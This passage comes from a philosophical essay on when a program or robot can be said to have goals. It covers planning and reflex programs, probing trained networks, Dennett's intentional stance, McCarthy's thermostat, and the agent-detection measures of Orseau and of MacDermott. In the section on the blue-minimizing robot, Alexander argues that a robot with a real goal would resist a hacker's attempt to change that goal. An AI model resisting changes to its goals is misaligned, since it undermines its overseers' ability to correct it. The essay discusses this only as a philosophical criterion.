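Skilled people often act more like the habitual rats than the planning program. Russell and Norvig themselves observe that people have many learned connections between conditions and actions, including some they use in driving. An experienced driver who brakes behind another car probably doesn't compare alternatives. If pursuing a goal required a search each time, a learner who has to think about every move would be pursuing a safe journey more fully than the expert, which seems wrong.

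A defender can reply that habits fill in the details of plans that people do work out. The driver brakes by habit but chose the destination, and will think again if the road is closed. The psychologist Anderson (1993) argued that problem solving organises human thought, and that means-ends analysis is its main form. If he is right, the expert's habits are exceptions within a larger process that fits the view. But this reply works only where that larger process exists, so it does not apply to a program that consists only of habits.

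Another reply is that something else may have worked out how to reach the goal beforehand, as when Kaelbling's compiler turns goals into a circuit. One could say that the compiler and the circuit together pursue the goal, though the circuit alone does not. This is consistent but odd. If two robots ran identical circuits, one produced by the compiler and the other by accident, only the first robot would be part of a system that pursues a goal.

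It may be better to weaken the requirement, so that a program must represent the outcome but need not search through sequences of actions. Hommel's theory of human action fits this weaker requirement. In this theory, people store memories that link movements with their sensory effects. Their current drives, needs and instructions supply criteria, the memories compete, and the one whose effects best match the criteria determines the action. Because the criteria come from several sources, the result is a compromise and may not be especially coherent or rational.

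Some experiments support the idea that people represent outcomes in this way. Hommel reviews findings that people start an action sooner when its expected effect matches it, for instance in position or meaning. The effect hasn't happened when the movement begins, so the expectation must cause the earlier start. This is decent evidence that people represent the results of even simple actions in advance, but it doesn't show that they compare alternative plans.

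Under the weaker requirement, more programs would count as pursuing a goal, including Nilsson's *goto(loc)*, which has a stored destination and three rules but never predicts anything. Someone who thinks a program must work out how to reach its goal will not want to count *goto(loc)*.

### Finding a goal inside a trained network

We can point to the goal in the planning program because it is the input g, but a trained neural network has nothing labelled as its goal. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that a training procedure adjusted, and nobody wrote any of them to represent a goal.

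Hommel warns against assuming an internal goal whenever behaviour looks purposeful. In a 1944 study by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described them as characters with intentions. Valentino Braitenberg later imagined very simple vehicles whose sensors and motors would make them move in ways that looked just as purposeful to observers. Hommel concludes that the goal is mainly in the observer's head, and that only evidence can settle whether anything in the agent corresponds to it.

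Researchers can look for that evidence in a network by probing, which means trying to read a quantity from the network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard describe accounts on which a goal is whatever causes the behaviour associated with having it, so detecting a goal means probing for objectives that nobody specified. It is hard to know what a probe has found. Suppose we train a network to take the corridor robot to the lamp, and find an internal number that is positive when the lamp is to the right and negative when it is to the left. The number might be part of a goal, a record of where the lamp is, or just a copy of the sensor reading. Changing its sign could make the robot turn round in all three cases.

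The planning program provides better criteria. Its goal stays the same while the robot's position and sensor readings change. As in the corridor tests, changing the goal changes where the robot ends up, while marking a crate on the map changes only the route. If one internal state of a network controlled the destination in this way, and other states affected only the route, there would be good reason to think the first state represented a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise goal information.

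These criteria assume that the goal and the description of the environment are separate. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions this assumption. Reinforcement learning normally uses one component to represent states and another, the reward function, to evaluate them. The alternative is that the representation and the evaluation arise together from the agent's goal. The reflex program's sensor crudely illustrates this, since "lamp to the right" describes the corridor only in terms that matter for getting to the lamp. If a network's description of its environment depended on its goal throughout, we might be unable to change one without changing the other.

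A defender can treat the criteria as matters of degree, as the comparison with a model case allows. A network in which one small part controls the destination across many conditions would then closely resemble the planning program, and one that thoroughly mixes goal and description would resemble it less. This seems reasonable, but it gives up the sharp line between programs that hold a goal and those that don't. It also leaves open how much resemblance is enough when the internal evidence is unclear and the behaviour is easy to predict from a goal.

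## The view that a program has a goal when the goal predicts it best

On the third view, a program has a goal if assuming that goal lets us predict what the program will do better, or with less effort, than describing its mechanism would. We therefore don't need to look inside the program to find its goal. Someone who had seen the planning program and the reflex program only in a clear corridor would have equally good reason to say that each has the goal of reaching the lamp.

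### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the view in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess computer. He describes three ways to predict its next move. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the physical state of the machine's parts, which would work in principle but take enormous labour. From the design stance, one assumes that the parts work as intended and traces the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and works out what the most rational move would be.

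Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player. The choice of stance is practical, and a person can change it at will. An opponent uses the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer uses the design stance, and someone repairing it uses the physical stance, since a breakdown is by definition a departure from the design.

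In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to use the intentional stance. We decide to treat something as a rational agent, then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. We work out its desires in the same way, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. As a rough rule, we assume it believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go to the cheese without knowing anything about its training.

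Dennett's two accounts differ on how much follows from a successful prediction. In 1971, he said only that we can explain and predict the chess computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and set aside whether it really has them. By 1981, he argued that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Only the later claim competes with the other views of goals, because it leaves no further question about whether the computer really wants to win.

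The strategy also works on some unlikely things. Dennett tells of an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by assuming that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. If successful prediction were enough, lightning would have a goal. Defenders of the view therefore need to compare predicting from the goal with other ways of predicting the same behaviour.

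### A stone, a thermostat and a Go-playing network

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison for three of Dennett's examples, the first of which is a falling stone. The claim that the stone wants to reach the ground predicts that it will come down, but doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws predict both, so the goal adds nothing to the prediction.

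A thermostat can be described by a rule, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally short and simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case.

The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The complete program searches through possible continuations, but the network can choose a move without any search and still play at a high level. A description of its mechanism would be mostly a huge list of numbers with no obvious pattern, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is only a few words. The network alone is one of the clearest cases of pursuing a goal on the predictive view, but a weak case on the view that a program must work out how to reach its goal.

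Even when a goal is easy to state, it can be hard to predict the network's next move from it, because that requires knowing what a good move would be. Dennett acknowledges that his predictions of the chess computer may be poor if he is worse than the computer at finding the best move. A beginner can confidently predict that AlphaGo's network will win, but has little idea where it will play next. Goals often predict the result of behaviour much better than the steps towards it, so whether a goal predicts "best" depends partly on which of these we want to predict.

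### McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs to thermostats

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended a similar position, with programs in mind, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A legitimate ascription is not always very useful, though. He calls it useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

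The hardest case for McCarthy is a program whose complete code we have. We could simulate it and its environment without using the concept of belief at all. He gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals anyway:

- We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we do know about it.
- A simulation might be a billion times too slow, or we might not know enough about the environment to run one.
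- Beliefs and goals may let us derive general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- The designer probably had something like these beliefs and goals in mind, so they can help us find mistakes. We can identify a false belief first and then read only enough of the code to see what caused it.

McCarthy's simple thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs and a goal to the thermostat has only "modest intellectual benefit", since we can understand it without them. The benefit is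 greater for thermostats in general, because we can ascribe the same beliefs and goal to models that measure temperature in different ways.

McCarthy (1983) gave another reason for starting with a case as easy as the thermostat. He compared leaving thermostats out to starting the number system at two because nobody needs numbers to count zero things or one thing. Mathematicians have found that the system makes more sense with zero and one included.

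McCarthy limits these ascriptions with several criteria. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change reasonably as new inputs arrive. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should prefer the ascription that accounts for the behaviour with the fewest beliefs, so we ascribe none to a stone that never does anything. Complexity is not a criterion. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to a car.

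McCarthy also describes a fault in his own heating system. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was the cause, because a stuck valve had kept a controller from turning off the hot water. Still, each hypothesis gave him a specific part to check, so ascribing beliefs was of some practical use even in a system this simple.

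The same approach helps with Taylor's worry about identifying the goals of inanimate things. The thermostat warmed by a desk lamp keeps the room near 17 degrees although it is set to 20. McCarthy suggests ascribing beliefs about the actual temperature when the thermometer might be wrong. We could then say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and falsely believes that it is, or that it wants the room to be at 17 and correctly believes that it is. Both descriptions fit the behaviour so far, but if someone switches off the lamp, the room will warm to about 20 degrees, as only the first description predicts.

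McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, observe that a system can usually be interpreted as having goals and beliefs in more than one way. They also prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. The predictive view therefore needs some way to measure how good an interpretation is.

### Choosing between agents and devices with Bayes' rule

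Orseau and colleagues measure this by calculating the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour. To describe a system as a device, they specify directly how its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs. To describe it as an agent, they specify a function that it tries to maximise and derive its actions from that. The same system can fit both descriptions, so the probability reflects which one explains its behaviour better and does not depend on its internal workings.

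The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which agent the system might be. Each side of the comparison is therefore a mixture, meaning a weighted average over many possibilities. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outputs, the mixtures are

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)  for devices, and

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)  for agents.

Here d(y | x) is the probability that a particular device would produce those outputs, π_u(y | x) is the corresponding probability for an agent with the goal u, and the weights on each side add up to 1. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

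P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For example, suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions and might be trying to reach any one of four places. It takes ten steps. Each step is the only best move towards one of the places, and is not a best move towards any of the others.

Consider the agents first. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent makes the best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes an error, and they treat every error rate ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the goal that fits, the probability of ten best moves is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all the error rates. For each of the other goals, all ten moves are errors. The probability is then (1/3)¹⁰ × 1/11, or about 0.0000015, because there are three wrong moves at each step. Since each goal has a weight of 1/4,

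M_g ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 ≈ 0.0227.

The devices in this model respond to a context, which consists of what is in the cell ahead and which way the robot last moved. In each context, the device makes each of the four moves with some fixed probability, and the observer treats all combinations of these probabilities as equally likely. It follows that if the robot has been in a context n times and has made a certain move k times there, the probability that it will make that move next time is (k + 1)/(n + 4). If all ten steps repeat the same move in the same context, as they might when the robot walks straight across an empty floor,

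M_d = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 6/1716 ≈ 0.0035.

The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.0227/(0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87.

Now suppose the route winds so that the robot meets each of five contexts twice and makes the same move both times. Each context contributes 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, so M_d = (1/10)⁵ = 0.00001. The agent mixture still gives 1/44, because all ten moves are the best ones for the same goal. The probability of an agent rises to 0.9996.

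The device explanation does worse on the winding route because it needs a separate habit for each context, while one goal accounts for all five. Jonathan Bennett makes a similar point about animals in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiological description probably won't reveal anything that only these behaviours share, but the goal of getting food unifies them. A thermostat, by contrast, has one switch and responds to one kind of reading, so a description of its mechanism already gives a unified account of its behaviour.

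### Tests in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), each a possible goal. The system was a triangle whose moves the experimenters could choose. Each context combined one of six kinds of thing in the cell ahead with one of four directions for the last move. This gives 24 contexts and about 280 trillion devices that always respond the same way to the same context.

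The table gives −ln of the probability that each mixture assigned to the behaviour, so lower numbers mean better predictions. If two numbers differ by 1, the mixture with the lower number assigned the behaviour a probability e (about 2.7) times as high as the other mixture did.

| Behaviour | Devices | Agents | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
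| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

When the triangle went directly to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture gave its behaviour about 940 times the probability that the device mixture did. The triangle wasted 30 steps on its way to the blue balloon but was still classified as an agent, because that balloon was hard to get to and the triangle was unlikely to reach it without aiming for it.

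The fourth result depended on a change to the agent model. At first, an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, and the agents' figure was 92.14, much worse than the devices' 64.49, so the triangle would have counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed an agent to switch goals, with a probability that fell as the run went on, and the agents' figure for the same behaviour improved to 30.30.

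For the random moves, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but neither mixture predicted the moves well. An observer who gave each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The method has to divide the probability between agents and devices, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other predicted the moves worse.

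In another test, the triangle turned whenever it faced a wall, and the probability that it was an agent was again 0.00. Orseau and colleagues note that a simple rule about turning explains this behavior without any goal, though people might be tempted to say that the system wants to avoid walls. They may be right, but the experiment didn't compare the rule with the goal of avoiding walls, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons.

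In these tests, the calculation gives sensible answers for a few simple paths that the experimenters picked. Orseau and colleagues leave others to test how well its answers match people's judgements.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of deciding whether it is an agent. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness. The mouse-and-cheese definition that Rajcic and Søgaard examine comes from this measure.

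The procedure starts with a causal model of which variables affect which others. In the mouse example, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse moves left or right. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then posits a utility, a number for how good each result would be for the mouse. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

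MacDermott and colleagues next work out how a mouse with this utility would behave. They don't assume that it would always succeed, since an incompetent mouse can still have a goal. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, under these policies, the probability of a move d is proportional to exp(β × U(d)), where U(d) is the move's expected utility. The mouse moves at random when β is 0 and chooses the better move more reliably as β increases.

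The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does, minus the accuracy of random guessing:

score = max over β of E[ln π_β(D) − ln(1/n)],

where D is the mouse's actual move, n is the number of possible moves, and E is the average over what the mouse does. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, which also gives this move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how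 unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure at getting cheese is an accident.

Fitting β also means that the units of utility don't matter. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2 would raise the average log-probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed even though it behaves the same way.

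The same calculation works for a single step in the corridor when the lamp is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The reflex program scores 0.69 for the goal of moving towards the lamp. The fixed-sequence program always steps right, so it moves towards the lamp only half the time and scores 0. But it scores 0.69 for the goal of being further right. We can use the score to show that the fixed-sequence program isn't pursuing the lamp, but not to rule out that it is pursuing something else.

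#### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it an extra square upward. The agent gets a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They calculated one score using this reward as the posited utility. For a second score, they used a neural network to search for the utility that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

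In one experiment, the agent made the best move except when it made errors at a set rate. With 10% errors, it scored 2.4 on the true reward and 26.1 on the best utility that the search found. With 50% errors, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% errors they were 0.008 and 0.091. Both scores fell to almost nothing as the behaviour became more random, as one would want. More surprisingly, the true reward predicted the agent much worse than another utility did, even when the agent made the best move 90% of the time. A likely reason is that the agent made errors as often next to the cliff as elsewhere, whereas an agent with the goal of avoiding the −10 penalty would make fewer errors there.

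In the other experiment, the agent made no errors but its task became easier, because the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell by about half overall, though it rose slightly at the end. When a goal is easy, many policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The other score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the goal region. The goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal its designers had specified. On the predictive view, the narrower goal therefore seems to be a better candidate for the agent's actual goal.

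In the first row, the true reward did better than the best utility the search found. A perfect search over a flexible enough set of utilities would do at least as well as the true reward, so the figures in the last column are lower bounds.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a program's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate condition, the program's score for the condition is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Suppose that the corridor robot's moves affect its battery only by determining whether it is at the lamp. Its behaviour is then at least as strong evidence for the goal of being at the lamp as for the goal of having a charged battery. To tell the two goals apart, we would have to change the connection between the lamp and the battery, as psychologists do when they devalue a rat's reward.

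The measure also omits a comparison that the predictive view requires, between the goal and the best available mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison, but MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random guessing instead. A program could therefore score highly for a goal even though a simple rule would predict its behavior just as well, as is probably the case with the thermostat.

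### How the answer depends on the observer

The main drawback of the predictive view is that whether a program has a goal depends on what the observer assumes. The ten-step example shows how large this effect can be.

One assumption is the observer's prior probability of an agent. Lowering it from 50% to 1% reduces the probability of an agent from 0.87 to about 0.06 for the straight route, but only from 0.9996 to 0.96 for the winding route.

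The assumptions about devices matter just as much. If the observer assumes that a device has one usual move in each context and makes errors at an unknown rate, instead of treating all combinations of probabilities as equally likely, the device mixture for the straight route gives 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, the same as the agent mixture. The probability of an agent drops to 0.5, which seems more reasonable for a robot that has only walked in a straight line. On the winding route, each context contributes 1/9 instead of 1/10, and the probability of an agent is still above 0.999.

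The probability also depends on the list of candidate goals. If there are N equally weighted goals and the ten steps are best for only one of them, the original calculation for the straight route gives 26/(26 + N), which is 0.87 with four goals, 0.5 with 26 and about 0.2 with 100. If the list omits the robot's actual destination and none of the robot's moves is the best one for any listed goal, the probability falls to about 0.0004. An observer who lists too many goals or omits the right one can therefore mistake an agent for a device.

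One could try to avoid these choices by considering every possible device and every possible goal, with more weight on those that take fewer bits to describe. Orseau and colleagues discuss this option. The possible devices include some that run an agent, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long we watch it. They also consider giving less weight to devices that take a long time to compute their outputs. But the calculation doesn't penalize the time needed to work out an agent's best actions, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description. This may well give better answers, but the theorists chose this correction, and we can't learn whether it is the right one by observing the system's behaviour.

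The score that MacDermott and colleagues give a program also depends on the choice of variables. If the utility can depend on the program's own actions, every program that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can posit a utility that rewards exactly what it does. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If a program is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. They therefore treat a score as evidence about a program's goals relative to certain variables, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

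The score also depends on the conditions in which we observe the program, because it reflects only the situations the program actually gets into. Two almost identical programs can have very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. For example, the fixed-sequence program in the corridor appears to have the goal of being in cell 5, but when a wheel slips, it stops in cell 4.

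Critics can also ask whether goals would exist for an observer who didn't need them to predict behavior. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who know physics well enough to predict the movements of everyone on a stock exchange from the particles alone. To them, it seems, people would be no more believers than thermostats are, and we would count as believers only to observers with our limitations. Dennett replies that the Martians would still be missing something if they didn't also see us as having beliefs and goals.

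McCarthy's reasons suggest that attributing a goal to the robot may capture a real regularity in its behavior, which is that it always ends up at the lamp. A Martian could calculate where the robot will go from each starting position without noticing this regularity, but it would still hold, and it supports predictions about untried starting positions. The observer's assumptions affect how much evidence is needed to establish the regularity and whether "it is trying to reach the lamp" is the best way to express it.

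## The view that a program's goals belong to its makers

On the fourth view, a program only executes instructions, and any goal it seems to have belongs to the people who wrote it or use it. The corridor robot's reflex program has three rules about which way to step. Its author wanted the robot to get to the lamp. Once we know the rules and what the author wanted, saying that the program also wants to reach the lamp seems to add nothing.

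People who hold this view can explain why we talk as if machines had goals. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, observes that we also say an automatic door knows when to open. He thinks our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in words that literally apply only to us.

### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the writer Scott Alexander makes the case with an imaginary robot that has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program only makes it move forward a certain distance, sweep the camera around, measure the colour of the image and, if the blue component is above a threshold, stop and fire the laser at whatever looks blue before moving on.

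Anyone watching the robot would probably say its goal is to destroy blue objects. It might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon that the US Department of Homeland Security built to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

Suppose a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres away. The robot ignores the projector, which isn't blue, and fires at the hologram, but the beam goes straight through. It does this every time it enters the room. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the program has no rule that would make the robot do so.

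Next, someone covers the camera with a colour-inverting lens that makes blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't try to stop this person, unless the person is wearing blue. Once the lens is on, the robot shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone, rather than correcting for the lens by firing at things that look yellow.

Alexander also imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence that can learn about the robot only by observing its behavior. The module might conclude that it is on a mission to rid the world of blue. If we taught it how holograms work, it would know that the laser was achieving nothing, but the robot would keep firing because the code controlling the laser would not have changed.

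One could look for a more complicated goal that fits all this behaviour, such as minimising whatever looks blue through the current lens, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means matching a formula so closely to the data points that it misses the real pattern. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The goal belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and was lost when someone turned it into code.

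The hologram alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, since a soldier who had never heard of holograms might also fire at one. The intelligent module strengthens the case because nothing it learns can affect the laser, whereas a soldier who learned the truth would probably stop firing.

### The thermostat outside its room

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, one reader objected that pointing to the robot's program doesn't show it has no goal, any more than pointing out that it is made of atoms does. Explaining how something pursues a goal doesn't show that it has none. In the surroundings the robot was built for, firing the laser reduces the number of blue objects towards zero, so the robot is a feedback system with zero as its target. The Department of Homeland Security also has a goal, but a different one.

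Alexander answered that a real goal stays the same when the context changes. If a robot really had the goal of killing terrorists, it would resist a hacker who tried to make it build cars instead, because more terrorists would survive if it built cars. The blue-minimizing robot does not resist anyone who changes its lens or its program.

The reader then gave the example of a thermostat. If we take it off the wall and warm or cool its sensor by hand, it seems only to respond to stimuli, as a switch that closes at one temperature and opens at another. Back in its room, the thermostat affects the temperature that its sensor measures. A candle near the sensor makes the rest of the room colder because the thermostat turns off the heating, and someone who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that candles chill rooms. A test that removes a program from its normal surroundings can therefore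 hide what makes it look goal-directed.

Alexander accepted this description of the thermostat but still classed his own robot as stimulus and response. He agreed that the robot has goals under what he took to be the reader's definition, and restated his claim to say that these goals are not "context-independent and reflective". This is much weaker than the claim that the robot has no goals.

It also sets a standard that the planning program fails. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 of the corridor, the lamp is in cell 5, and someone has crossed the sensor's wires, swapping "left" and "right". The reflex program takes the robot to cell 1 and keeps pushing against the wall. The planning program infers that the lamp is in cell 1 or 2, tries both and stops in cell 1. It can't plan to repair or protect the sensor, because its map contains only cells and the openings between them.

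A program with a model of its own sensor might do better on Alexander's test, even though it would still be executing instructions, including the ones that led it to guard the sensor. Executing instructions therefore can't be what makes a program fail the test.

### Whose goal it is and whether it comes about

Another commenter thought that the robot and its designers work towards the same end, but that only the designers intend it. They thought better algorithms would make the robot more effective without giving it any intentions. The commenter thus separated whether a goal is the program's own from whether the program reliably achieves it.

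People, too, can achieve a goal without caring about it, as when someone paid to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees does it perfectly but is indifferent to the plants. They can also sincerely want something, such as to give up smoking, and fail for years.

The hologram and the lens affect how reliable the robot is, because it won't reduce the amount of blue when either is present. The claim that the goal belongs to the Department of Homeland Security concerns only who owns the goal, and a bystander in a blue shirt is in the same danger whoever owns it.

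### Searle's argument

Searle's best-known argument is about understanding language, but he draws a conclusion about intentionality in general. Intentionality is the property some mental states have of being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle counts desires and intentions among these states, so his conclusion also covers goals in the sense of things someone wants or intends.

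Searle imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, although he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules for sending symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

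One reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Its symbols would then be connected to things in the world, and the robot could move around and hammer nails. Searle answers that he could take the computer's place in the robot too. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some he sent out would move the robot's limbs. He would not see what was in front of the camera or intend to move the robot's arms. According to Searle, the robot would have no intentional states either, and would move only because of its wiring and program.

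The argument applies to the planning program as much as to the reflex program. Suppose we replace the name of each cell with a meaningless shape, write out which shape leads to which, and hand someone the shape that stands for cell 5. This person could follow the rules for breadth-first search and produce a route for the robot without knowing that the shapes stood for places. If Searle is right, a program can take a goal as input and work out how to reach it without having a goal of its own.

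Critics object that the person in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle replies that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply isn't decisive, because a system inside a person can work towards something the person never thinks about, as the kidneys do when they regulate water in the blood. Searle would deny that kidneys intend anything, and he thinks counting such systems as minds would force us to say the stomach understands things. The disagreement is therefore about what it takes for a system to have a goal of its own.

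Searle allows that a program could match everything a native speaker does. He says that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would rightly attribute intentionality to it until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't limit the results a program can bring about. He also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. That warning may apply to a robot's wanting to reach a lamp, but not to its arrival, because the robot really moves there.

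Searle regards brains as machines, and allows that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think and intend. He therefore doesn't limit goals to living things, but he claims that a program isn't enough by itself to produce thought or intention, whatever machine runs it.

### Goals that come from self-maintenance

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from biology. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ask how a system can fail by its own standards. They think these standards come from the way a living thing keeps itself going. For example, the heart has the function of pumping blood because the liver, the lungs and the other organs depend on it to do so, and it depends on them in turn. A heart that pumps too slowly is bad for the organism itself, whatever anyone else wants from it.

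This account extends the idea from organs to behaviour. A habit tends to maintain itself, because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. Over a lifetime, an animal's habits come to depend on one another and form an identity that its actions can support or damage. In this account, the animal's most general goal is to maintain this organisation of habits, and its more specific goals are means to that end.

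Barandiaran and Rama hold that behaviour has a purpose in this sense only if the goal shapes it from the start. The agent must also be able to compensate for disturbances and find another way if something blocks its path. When it succeeds, it must move on to something else that matters to it. When it fails, it must adjust its approach, try a different one, or turn to another goal. A robot that stops at the end of a task may only have reached the end of its instructions, without the success mattering to it.

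They illustrate this with a well-known mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but a few seconds later the infant still reaches for A. Right after the failed search, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests they expected to find the toy. Some later correct the mistake, and others get frustrated and give up. The first mistake looks rather like the blue-minimizing robot's repeated shots at the hologram, except that the failure has consequences for the infant.

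In this account, a machine can be goal-directed towards an end that its designer or user has assigned to it, but it doesn't pursue a purpose of its own. This holds even if the corridor robot has to charge its battery at the lamp and can't find the lamp again without power. A robot with a flat battery can sit on a shelf for a year and then start up as before, while an organism that stops maintaining itself falls apart. The robot's rules for moving also don't depend on one another for their survival the way an animal's habits do. An engineer could perhaps build something that maintained itself more fully, and the account seems to leave room for this.

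If all goals serve self-maintenance, it is not obvious how someone could have the goal of dying to save a stranger. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the person is maintaining an identity and not just a body, but then it is less clear which actions would not count as self-maintenance.

Some of their requirements affect reliability, and programs can meet these. For example, the planning program finds another route when a crate blocks the corridor. They also require that success or failure affect the system's own continued existence, but this concerns only whose goal it is.

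### Would the program have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that we can apply without deciding what matters to a system. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They argue that the method Orseau and colleagues developed could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it relies only on what a system actually does.

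Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

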